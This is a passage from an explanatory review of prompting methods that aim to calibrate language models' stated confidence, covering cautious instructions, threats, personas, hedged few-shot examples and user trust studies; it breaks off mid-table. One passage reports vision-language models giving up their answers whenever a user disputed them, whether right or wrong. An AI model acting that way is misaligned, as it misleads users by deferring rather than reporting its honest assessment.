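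All five of their instructions asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The plain instruction contained only this request, and the other four added a warning, a direct order about the confidence, or both. The table shows the percentage-point change in GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence, relative to the plain instruction, when the model answered without reasoning first.

| Instruction | What it adds | Average change | Range over the seven sets |
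|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Avoid confident wrong answers, and give low confidence almost everywhere | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | Avoid confident wrong answers | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | Avoid unconfident right answers | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | Avoid unconfident right answers, and give high confidence almost everywhere | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

The "cautious" instruction is close to what a worried user might write. It told GPT-3.5 that it was making important decisions and "should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". This had almost no effect. The "confident" instruction, which warned against the opposite mistake, lowered confidence slightly more.

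Only the instruction to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers" made a large difference, probably because a model can follow it without distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones, which the milder warning requires. The "very confident" instruction did little to raise GPT-3.5's confidence, probably because it was already so high.

### Combining the five replies

SteerConf doesn't use the cautious reply by itself. It asks each question five times, once with each instruction, and combines the replies. If μ is the mean of the five confidence figures and σ their standard deviation, then:

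Confidence consistency = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Answer consistency = share of the five replies that give the most common answer

Combined confidence = μ × answer consistency × confidence consistency

The method assumes that a model that has learned an answer well will repeat it, with similar confidence, whatever the instruction. Suppose a model has to count the fruit in a list. It answers 7 with 40% confidence under the very cautious instruction, and 8 with 80%, 90%, 90% and 100% confidence under the other four. The mean confidence is 80% and the standard deviation is 21 percentage points, so the confidence consistency is 1 / (1 + 0.21/0.80) = 0.79. Four of the five answers agree, so the answer consistency is 0.8. The combined confidence is 0.80 × 0.8 × 0.79, or about 51%.

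On an easier question, the model might give the same answer under all five instructions, with confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Its combined confidence would be 92%, because its responses varied very little between the instructions.

SteerConf then uses the combined confidence to choose one of the five answers. It numbers the instructions from −2 (very cautious) to 2 (very confident) and calculates:

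Index = 5 × (combined confidence − lowest confidence) / (highest confidence − lowest confidence), rounded down

For the fruit, this is 5 × (0.51 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so the method returns the plain instruction's answer, 8. The published formula is incomplete because it selects no answer when the index is 3 or more and divides by zero when all five confidence figures are the same.

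Both consistency scores are at most 1, so the combined confidence cannot exceed the mean. The method lowers confidence on nearly every question, and lowers it most when the replies vary. This suits an overconfident model, but it can lower confidence too far. When Llama 3 answered the business ethics questions without reasoning, SteerConf raised its ECE from 0.150 to 0.265, probably by making it underconfident.

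### How much of the gain comes from caution

When the models reasoned step by step, the full method reduced GPT-3.5's average ECE from 0.298 to 0.127 and raised its average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.75. GPT-4's average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.072, and its average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.81.

Zhou and colleagues report the ECE and AUROC of the very cautious instruction alone for only one case, GPT-3.5 on object counting. With the plain instruction, the model stated 100% confidence in answers that were right about half of the time. The very cautious instruction raised the AUROC by "29%" and cut the ECE by "16%". Elsewhere the paper writes percentage points as percentages, so the AUROC probably rose from about 0.50 to 0.79. On these questions, this one prompt achieved most of the improvement of the full method, which uses five prompts. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.825 and cut the ECE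 by 18 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 22 points with it.

A rough calculation extends the comparison to other questions. If the plain instruction's calibration error was all overconfidence, and the cautious instruction changed only the confidence, subtracting the fall in confidence from the ECE gives the overconfidence gap that remains. These figures are for GPT-3.5 without reasoning:

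| Questions | Plain ECE | Fall in confidence when very cautious | Estimated gap left | Full SteerConf ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.260 | 0.366 | 0.228 |
| Dates | 0.602 | 0.253 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| Object counting | 0.456 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.275 |
| StrategyQA | 0.296 | 0.169 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| Business ethics | 0.260 | 0.205 | 0.055 | 0.108 |

The real ECE of the cautious instruction could be higher than the estimated gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the estimate. Even so, the full method looks clearly better only on GSM8K. The estimates also show that a fixed instruction to be less confident doesn't reliably match the reduction to the model's overconfidence. It lowered confidence by about 20 points on business ethics, which was nearly enough, but by only 26 points on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 needed a reduction of more than 60.

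Some of the method's gain in AUROC comes from asking five times rather than from the wording. Sampling the plain prompt five times, as Xiong and colleagues did, gave GPT-3.5 an AUROC of 0.73 on five of the question sets, and SteerConf reached only 0.75. SteerConf had the lower ECE, 0.117 against 0.187. For Llama 3, the different instructions seem to have helped more, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.65 for simple repetition. However, some of the SteerConf paper's figures for Llama 3 are unreliable. Its tables list SteerConf's ECE on the law questions as 0.209 in one place and 0.033 in another.

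The rule for choosing an answer also reduced GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common of the five answers instead is better for most purposes. It raised accuracy to 66.8%, with almost the same ECE (0.129 against 0.126) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.72 against 0.75).

SteerConf did badly in a later comparison. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tested it on three 7-billion-parameter models against ordinary prompts with a few worked examples. On the reading test RACE, Mistral's accuracy was 41% with SteerConf and 61% with the examples, and its ECE was 0.047 against 0.032. SteerConf also had lower accuracy and a higher ECE in all twelve comparisons on four further benchmarks, but those figures look odd. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, each of the three models has an ECE 2.18 times as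 high with SteerConf as with the worked examples, and an accuracy 0.674 times as high. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same ratios three times, so these twelve results are weak evidence until someone replicates them.

### Threats and challenges

Another way to discourage overconfidence is to threaten the model. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) tested this on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had to mark each answer "certain" or "uncertain". For answers marked "certain", the threat was "You will be punished if the answer is not right". It did not specify the size of the punishment, unlike prompts that assign points to each outcome.

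On Dyn-VQA, a set of questions that combine an image with outside knowledge, the threat had mixed effects. The share of all answers that were both wrong and marked "certain" changed as follows:

| Model | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.5% | 20.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 16B | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (text only) | 9.9% | 1.8% |

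The last row is for a text-only model related to Qwen2.5-VL. This model answered the same questions, with the images described in words. Ding and colleagues blame weak instruction following for the failures, and the threat did reduce overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

The text-only result looks better than it is because the model had become cautious about almost everything. It marked 96% of its answers "uncertain", including more than 90% of the right ones. Before the threat, 53% of its "certain" answers were right, compared with 22% of its "uncertain" ones. With the threat, the figures were about 58% and 28%. The labels separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but the model now marked only about 4% of its answers "certain".

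Ding and colleagues also challenged the models after they had answered. The researchers began the next message with "I don't think your answer is right" and asked the model to reply "certain" only if it still believed its answer. The three models then replied "uncertain" in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the questions, and LLaVA did so every time.

A challenge can make a model's confidence labels match outcomes more often on hard questions because most of its answers are wrong. When a neutral follow-up message asked Qwen2.5-VL how sure it was on Dyn-VQA, its label matched the outcome for 33% of answers. After the challenge, the label matched for 81%. But only 19% of the answers were right, so writing "uncertain" every time would also have scored 81%. On MMMU Pro, a set of harder image questions that the model got right about half the time, the challenge lowered the score from 56% to 49%.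 The models accepted the conclusion given in the challenge whether or not their answers were right.

### A notice that facts are missing

A more specific instruction tells the model what information it is missing. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) tested one on 160 questions that take three steps to answer. The models received passages found by a search system and zero to three of the intermediate facts. The instruction told them how many facts were missing and to "Express genuine uncertainty about the parts you cannot verify from the provided facts."

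Unlike with an ordinary AUROC, a higher score in this experiment is worse. The score is the chance that the model sounds more confident on a question where a better search system would have improved its answer than on one where it wouldn't have. A score above 0.5 means that the model's confidence is misleading. Lathkar measured confidence by counting hedges and specific names in the model's wording.

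With one fact supplied, Claude Sonnet scored 0.656 without the notice, and GPT-4o scored 0.538 with it. A score of 0.5 means no relation, so GPT-4o's score was close to none. Lathkar, who had registered the test in advance, concluded that the notice works, but the difference of 0.118 mixes the effect of the notice with the difference between the models.

The experiment has no plain condition for GPT-4o. The nearest comparison within one model is a prompt that asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence out of five, without the notice:

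| Facts supplied | Claude Sonnet, no notice | GPT-4o, humility notice | GPT-4o, request for a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.560 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.538 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.550 | 0.515 |

With one fact, the difference within GPT-4o is 0.026 rather than 0.118. A single score near 0.5 on 160 questions has a standard error of almost 0.05, so this difference could easily be chance. With two or three facts, the notice did worse than the request for a rating. Asking for a rating may also change how a model words its answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the notice's effect either.

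GPT-4o's score of 0.538 with the notice is no evidence that the notice did anything, because GPT-4o scored 0.527 without it in a separate test. Claude Sonnet scored 0.702 in that test. Lathkar argues that the change of model probably makes the effect look smaller than it was, because GPT-4o's confidence was less misleading than Claude's to begin with. The scores better support the opposite conclusion, that the change makes the effect look larger.

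The two ways of measuring confidence also gave different results. With one fact supplied, GPT-4o's ratings of its confidence out of five scored 0.684, while the wording of the same replies scored 0.564. A prompt that makes a model's wording more cautious may therefore leave its numerical ratings as misleading as before.

### Personas and personalities

Instructions unrelated to a question's difficulty can also change stated confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The questions ranged from high school to doctoral level. The models estimated how many questions in a batch of ten they could answer correctly, and answered them separately.

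All three models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues subtracted the overconfidence gap without a persona from the gap with one. When accuracy is the same with and without the persona, the result is the difference in stated confidence. The models also stated more confidence as an Asian person than as a person of another race, and less as a woman than as a person of another gender. These differences follow stereotypes about the personas in the prompt. Opening a prompt with "You are an expert", as is common, may therefore make a model sound more reliable without improving its accuracy.

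*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of personalities. Five models rated passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, then stated their confidence in each rating. The prompt first gave the model a high or low level of one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness or neuroticism.

Prompting a model to adopt a careless personality reduced overconfidence most consistently. The prompt for this personality, low conscientiousness, described someone who dislikes schedules and leaves tasks until the last minute. It lowered confidence in wrong judgments in all 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt format. High neuroticism, an anxious and self-critical personality, did the same in most cases but not for DeepSeek-V3. A highly conscientious personality tended to increase confidence in right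 judgments but was worse at reducing overconfidence.

Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism also lowered confidence in right judgments. Chen and colleagues still count the overall effect as an improvement in calibration, because their measure combines 1 minus the mean confidence in wrong answers (R_O) with the mean confidence in right answers (R_U).

Combined score = 2 × R_O × R_U / (R_O + R_U)

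A higher score is better, but a uniform shift in confidence can raise it. In the earlier example, the model gets 70% of its answers right. If it always states 90% confidence, R_O is 0.1 and R_U is 0.9, so the combined score is 0.18. If it always states 70%, which is perfectly calibrated, the score is 0.42. If it always states 50%, the score rises to 0.50, although the model is now underconfident and its stated confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The careless personality's improvement in all 24 cases is therefore strong evidence that it lowers confidence, but not that it helps identify mistakes.

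### Whether caution helps to identify mistakes

A uniform shift in confidence cannot change the AUROC, so the object-counting result is the best evidence that caution can add information. With the plain instruction, GPT-3.5 stated 100% confidence for almost every answer, which left nearly every pair of right and wrong answers tied. Telling it to state low confidence broke many of these ties, mostly by giving the right answer the higher confidence. Answers that still had 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those with 10% were right about 10% of the time. The model had some information about which answers were doubtful, but its stated confidence did not reflect this until the prompt discouraged it from choosing the top of the scale.

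That case was unusually favourable, because an AUROC of 0.50 leaves a lot of room for improvement. When GPT-4 answered the business ethics questions without reasoning, its plain stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.84, and the full SteerConf method lowered it to 0.78. With step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93. A cautious instruction therefore seems most useful when a model would otherwise state nearly the same high confidence every time.

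Comparing confidence across several prompts may also help. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the human relevance labels from a model's judgments under all ten personalities and a neutral prompt. For Llama 3 8B without reasoning, the classifier's agreement with the human labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.267 with the model's stated confidence included and 0.224 without it. The second version also left out the neutral prompt's confidence, so the difference can't be attributed to the personalities alone.

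A model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, also contain information about correctness that its answers and token probabilities don't fully reflect. Miao and colleagues trained a small neural network on these activations to predict how far the model's probability for each answer option was from the truth, then corrected each probability by the predicted error. On MMLU, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.033, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 64%. For DeepSeek 7B, another model they tested, the middle layers gave the best results.

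The information was spread over many parts of the activations. Miao and colleagues broke the activations down into separate features and removed 300 of them one at a time. Each removal changed the ECE by about 0.0001 on average. Their method needs at least 8,400 graded questions and access to the model's internals, neither of which is available to someone who can only change the prompt.

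## Showing the model tentative example answers

A user can show a model examples of how to answer instead of describing it in an instruction. The prompt starts with several sample questions and answers, and the real question comes at the end. This is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. Because a language model continues the text it receives, it tends to follow the pattern of the examples. If every sample answer is one word long, its own answer will probably be one word long too. The examples don't change the model itself, so their effect lasts only as long as they remain in the prompt.

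Tentative example answers apply this to the model's confidence. The table shows two versions of a short prompt. All the sample answers are correct, and the versions differ only in which answers are hedged.

| Question in the prompt | Version A: every example hedged | Version B: only doubtful examples hedged |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, I think. | Paris. |
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au, I think. | Au. |
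| Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1902? | Theodor Mommsen, I think. | Theodor Mommsen, I think. |
| Who was vice president under Rutherford B. Hayes? | William Wheeler, I think. | William Wheeler, I think. |
| Which city hosted the 1956 Winter Olympics? | (left for the model) | (left for the model) |

Version A can teach a model to sound less certain, but not when to do so. A model that copies the pattern exactly will add "I think" to every answer, so its hedges won't help anyone decide which answers to check. The AUROC makes this precise. When an answer either has a hedge or doesn't, the formula simplifies to:

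AUROC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

If the model hedges everything, both shares are 100% and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a model that never hedges.

Version B can teach a model that some answers need a hedge and others don't, but the model has to infer the difference from the examples. Both hedged answers in the table are people's names, so the model might learn to hedge names rather than obscure facts. A larger and more varied set of examples makes this less likely.

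People also find it hard to predict which questions a model will be uncertain about. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who did early work on stated confidence, point out that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. Someone who hedged the example answers according to their own sense of difficulty would have hedged the wrong ones. The examples need to reflect the particular model's uncertainty, which someone has to measure first.

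### How often models hedge without examples

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models hedge by default. The researchers asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions and requested only accurate and concise answers. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. These percentages include answers with milder qualifications such as "likely", which the researchers did not count as hedges. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging.

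The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. By the formula above, that gives an AUROC of 0.57. The researchers got 0.56 by also taking milder and stronger wording into account. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but most wrong answers had no hedge.

Each question also had a second version that left out essential information. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged only slightly more of their wrong answers (27.3%, up from 22.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

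### Examples based on the model's own probabilities

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that a model could learn to state well-calibrated confidence in words. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on elementary mathematics problems to follow each answer with a phrase such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". They based the target confidence for each type of problem on how often the model got that type right. The model remained moderately calibrated on types of problem that differed from its training data. Its stated confidence did not simply copy its token probabilities, and simple clues such as the size of the numbers did not explain that confidence.

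Fine-tuning changes the model, but later work tried to get a similar effect from the prompt. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, a different team from the one behind SteerConf, note that about 50 examples had proved nearly as effective as fine-tuning on far larger datasets. They adapted the method to ordinary phrases:

1. They asked GPT-3 questions with known answers and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer.
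2. They chose 48 questions for which these probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%.
3. In one set of examples, they added "I'm sure" after the answer if the probability was above 50%, and nothing otherwise. In another set, they added a hedge if the probability was below 50%, and nothing otherwise.
4. They put one set of examples in the prompt and tested the model on 100 TriviaQA questions.

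This is version B with the model's own uncertainty in place of a person's guess about it. The results were weak:

| What the examples taught | Accuracy with the phrase | Accuracy without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hedge when the probability is low | 73.8% | 82.9% |
| Add "I'm sure" when the probability is high | 79.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-3's hedged answers were less accurate than its unhedged ones, as intended, but "I'm sure" made almost no difference. Even the hedges carried little information, since with these two accuracies the AUROC can't exceed 0.57, whatever share of the answers GPT-3 hedged. Sadi and colleagues found about the same AUROC for newer models with no examples.

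Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 used hedges when its probability for the first word of its new answer was below 50%, and expressions of certainty when it was above. They scored this with macro-F1, on which perfect use of a phrase scores 1 and random use scored 0.45. The best hedge scored 0.56 and the best expression of certainty 0.53. But GPT-3 did spread its probability over more alternatives when it added a hedge, so its hedges were somewhat connected to its internal uncertainty.

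A second experiment suggests why hedges worked better. Its prompts contained no examples but supplied the start of the answer, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and GPT-3 completed it. Over four sets of questions, GPT-3's average accuracy was 47% after hedges and 40% after expressions of certainty. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference on TriviaQA, with 82.2% and 79.3% respectively.

The researchers then counted such phrases in Stack Exchange posts, which form part of a common training dataset. Expressions of certainty appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while hedges appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people giving help write things like "I think this should work". A confident phrase may therefore lead the model to imitate people who don't know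 the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it.

Starting an answer with a hedge doesn't necessarily make it more accurate than starting with nothing. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 62.5% right with no opening phrase. Of the fifty openings, only "Online says it's" did better, with 66%.

The position of the phrase mattered more than its wording. GPT-3 got 80% of the questions right when the hedge came after the answer in the examples, 59% when it came before, and 78% when the examples had no such phrase. A model that hedges first also has to write the hedge before it has written the answer. For both reasons, the hedges in versions A and B follow the answers.

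### A few examples can make calibration worse

Few users will write 48 examples, and only one or two can make calibration worse. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with up to eight ordinary examples, none chosen to show doubt, and measured confidence from token probabilities. The table gives the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter model on four of the eight tasks the paper reports for that model.

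| Task | No examples | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| Topics of news stories (AG News) | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.191 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.289 |

The first example made calibration worse on six of the eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which calibration first worsens and then improves, but only one of those six tasks, film reviews, had returned to its original ECE by the eighth example.

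Accuracy also rose, which helps to explain the result. On the common-sense questions, the first example raised it from 36% to 59%. Mean confidence rose from about 40% to 82%, assuming all the calibration error was overconfidence. The example helped the model do the task but raised its confidence more than its accuracy. The examples for the science and common-sense questions also included written explanations, which may have added to the overconfidence.

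Varying the examples also helped. With eight different film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 0.064. Repeating the same material instead lowered accuracy to 82% or 61%, depending on how the researchers repeated it, and raised the ECE to 0.111 or 0.219.

These results apply only indirectly to tentative examples, because the researchers used base models and did not ask them to state their confidence. But the results do show that a couple of examples can't be assumed to be harmless.

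### Examples and faithful calibration in newer models

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) studied hedging on a much larger scale in *MetaFaith*, with 19 models and ten datasets. They measured faithful calibration much as Yona and colleagues had, by comparing a model's wording with the agreement among its sampled answers. Their overall score weights each level of internal confidence equally, so that many easy questions can't dominate it.

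When the prompt said nothing about uncertainty, GPT-5 averaged 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.48. These scores are consistent with models that hardly ever hedge. A model that states everything flatly, and whose internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, has an average mismatch of 0.5 and therefore a score of 0.5. Simply asking the models to express uncertainty, with the best of four wordings for each dataset, raised the averages to 0.64 and 0.61.

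Liu and colleagues then added other techniques to the most basic of these requests. They tested them on five models, with three sets of factual questions:

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| With examples | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| With examples that include reasoning | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
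| With step-by-step instructions | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Examples helped four of the five models by 0.04 to 0.06 and made the smaller Llama model worse. Examples that included reasoning helped all five.

The researchers got larger gains by describing the model as good at metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 20 prompts for each of three strategies. One strategy asked the model to reflect in writing on its thinking as it worked. Another described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty, and the third combined this description with examples of uncertain language. The third worked best in preliminary tests, so they used it in the main experiment. It raised the average score by up to 0.30 compared with no request and up to 0.24 compared with the basic request. Without the metacognitive part, the prompts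 gave no consistent gain.

These prompts also led to fewer refusals than the basic request. The models avoided answering about 1% of questions by default, 7% with the basic request and 2% with the metacognitive prompts. People preferred answers from the metacognitive prompts to baseline answers 83% of the time.

However, a model can raise its score by hedging every answer, which is a serious weakness. If a model words every answer to sound 50% certain, and its internal confidence is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average mismatch is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Version A could therefore beat every prompt in the table above without showing which answers are doubtful. Some of the gain from metacognitive prompts may come from more hedging overall.

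An earlier version of the paper gives some reason for this suspicion. In it, Liu and colleagues tested whether the average certainty of a model's wording rose and fell with its average internal confidence across datasets and simpler prompts. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of sixteen models. They did not report this test for the metacognitive prompts, so those prompts may have done better.

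### Telling the model to hedge only when it is unsure

An instruction can also state the rule that version B leaves the model to infer. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared a plain question with a prompt that also told the model to hedge when uncertain. They trained a small language model on people's ratings to convert the hedges into confidence scores. Some results on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions, were:

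| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.297 | 0.193 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.578 | 0.431 | 0.497 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

The higher AUROCs are the most encouraging result here, because hedging every answer equally could not have produced them. For Claude Sonnet 4, hedges were much more informative than percentages, which had an AUROC of only 0.492. For GPT-5, percentages were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.723, so its hedges left out information that its percentages contained.

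Part of the gain may come from refusals. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when calculating the AUROC but left it out of the ECE. If the instruction led a model to say "I don't know" to more of the questions it would have got wrong, its AUROC would rise even if its hedges were no better.

The same team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on hedged answers. They measured the model's uncertainty on 200 SimpleQA questions by sampling, then paired each question with answers worded to match that uncertainty. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the fine-tuned model did much better than the original model given only the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.733 versus 0.565. But it did worse on other SimpleQA questions (0.577 versus 0.663), even though its training questions came from that dataset.

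### Showing the model its own record

A prompt can also contain examples of the model's past confidence, along with how it turned out. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had each model answer 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and state its confidence in each answer. With four options and a stated confidence of c, the score was:

Score if right = 30 × log₂(4c)

Score if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

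A model that states 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, it gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99%, it gains only 60 if right but loses 187 if wrong. This scoring rule gives the best average score to a model whose stated confidence equals its chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages about 12 points per question if it states 60%, but loses about 2 per question if it states 90%.

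The researchers then put a record of all 50 rounds at the start of each new prompt. It listed the model's choice, confidence and score in each round, along with its running accuracy and average confidence. It also labelled the model "OVERCONFIDENT" if its average confidence was more than five points above its accuracy. The full method ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step."

The results below are averages over four models and three sets of questions. The mean confidence is again an upper limit, obtained by adding accuracy and ECE.

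| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 95% | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 91% | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 94% | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 90% | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report a 58% reduction in expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.311 to 0.130, but most of the reduction came from step-by-step reasoning, which made the answers more accurate. The record alone reduced ECE by about 10%. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the record lowered the models' confidence by about four percentage points, whether or not they reasoned first.

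The record's effect on AUROC depended on the model. Without reasoning, the record raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.651 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.565 to 0.606 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models' plain confidence figures had been little better than chance. The record lowered AUROC from about 0.72 to 0.684 for o3-mini and to 0.692 for gpt-oss-20B. Cautious instructions had a similar effect, helping most when the model's confidence had been almost uninformative.

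A record of past results is still attractive because it shows the model how overconfident it has been, which a fixed instruction to lower its confidence does not. But the model may be more or less overconfident on other tasks. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so a model's record there may overstate its overconfidence on, say, school mathematics.

### Examples that are always tentative

None of these results shows what version A would do. Zhou and colleagues always mixed hedged and unhedged examples, and the record in *REHEARSE* contains whatever confidence the model stated. No one seems to have published a direct test of uniformly tentative examples on current chatbots.

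The model would most likely hedge more often without becoming much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In SteerConf, however, telling GPT-3.5 to give low confidence for almost every answer made its confidence on object-counting questions more informative, because the model stopped stating 100% every time. Examples with several strengths of hedge might have a similar effect by giving the model more ways to express doubt, which examples that always say "I think" would not do.

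A useful experiment would compare versions A and B, using the same questions and answers in both, and would also test the same examples without hedges. It would report AUROC and ECE, and also accuracy, because the position of a hedge can change the answer. It should also include a second message in which the user disputes the answer. A model that has copied a tentative manner might give up right answers more easily, or it might be more willing to correct wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't study dialogue, so their results can't settle this.

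### How readers respond to expressed confidence

Even a well-placed hedge is useful only if readers interpret it correctly and act on it, and readers disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues note that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple". In the seven-language study by Terranova and colleagues, Japanese speakers read the most certain expressions as less confident than speakers of any of the other six languages did. Examples that convey the right level of doubt in English may therefore not do so in translation.

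*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how much expressed confidence affects readers in an experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a message in a separate bubble, or wording in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree". The confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how people react to confidence, not whether good calibration helps them.

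Participants reacted only slightly to the confidence the chatbot expressed, rating the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Whether the answer was right made almost the same difference (3.77 against 3.62), so many people gave fairly high ratings to wrong answers even when the chatbot expressed low confidence. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the chatbot expressed its confidence through wording in the answer, a label or a percentage.

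Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. After that, trust no longer differed between the kinds of indicator, and correctness became by far the strongest influence on it. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among participants who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. A hedge may therefore protect a chatbot's reputation a little when its answer turns out to be wrong, even if it does little to make readers doubt the answer beforehand.

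People don't agree on what a chatbot's confidence refers to, which is part of the difficulty. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched meanings during the interview. One said that high confidence would mean the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

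## Asking the model to judge an answer as if it were not its own

A chat assistant usually rates an answer it has just given in the same conversation. A user can change this by pasting the answer into a new message as if it came from somewhere else, asking for a confidence figure before the model answers, or telling the model to look for mistakes before rating the answer. None of these methods requires asking for caution or writing examples.

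### The ownership experiment

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They used the tuned versions of the six open models that they had compared with base models. For each MMLU question, they inserted one of the four options into the conversation as the answer. It appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. In outline, the two prompts were:

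| Part of the prompt | Answer in the assistant's turn | Answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "Answer the following multiple-choice question" | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" |
| Position of "Answer: B" | In the assistant's reply | In the user's message, below the options |
| Final question | How confident the model is that "your answer" is correct | How confident the model is that "the answer" is correct |

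The researchers repeated this for all four options and measured confidence with P(True), a percentage or one of seven phrases. The averages over the six models were:

| Method | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | Difference in ECE | Difference in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
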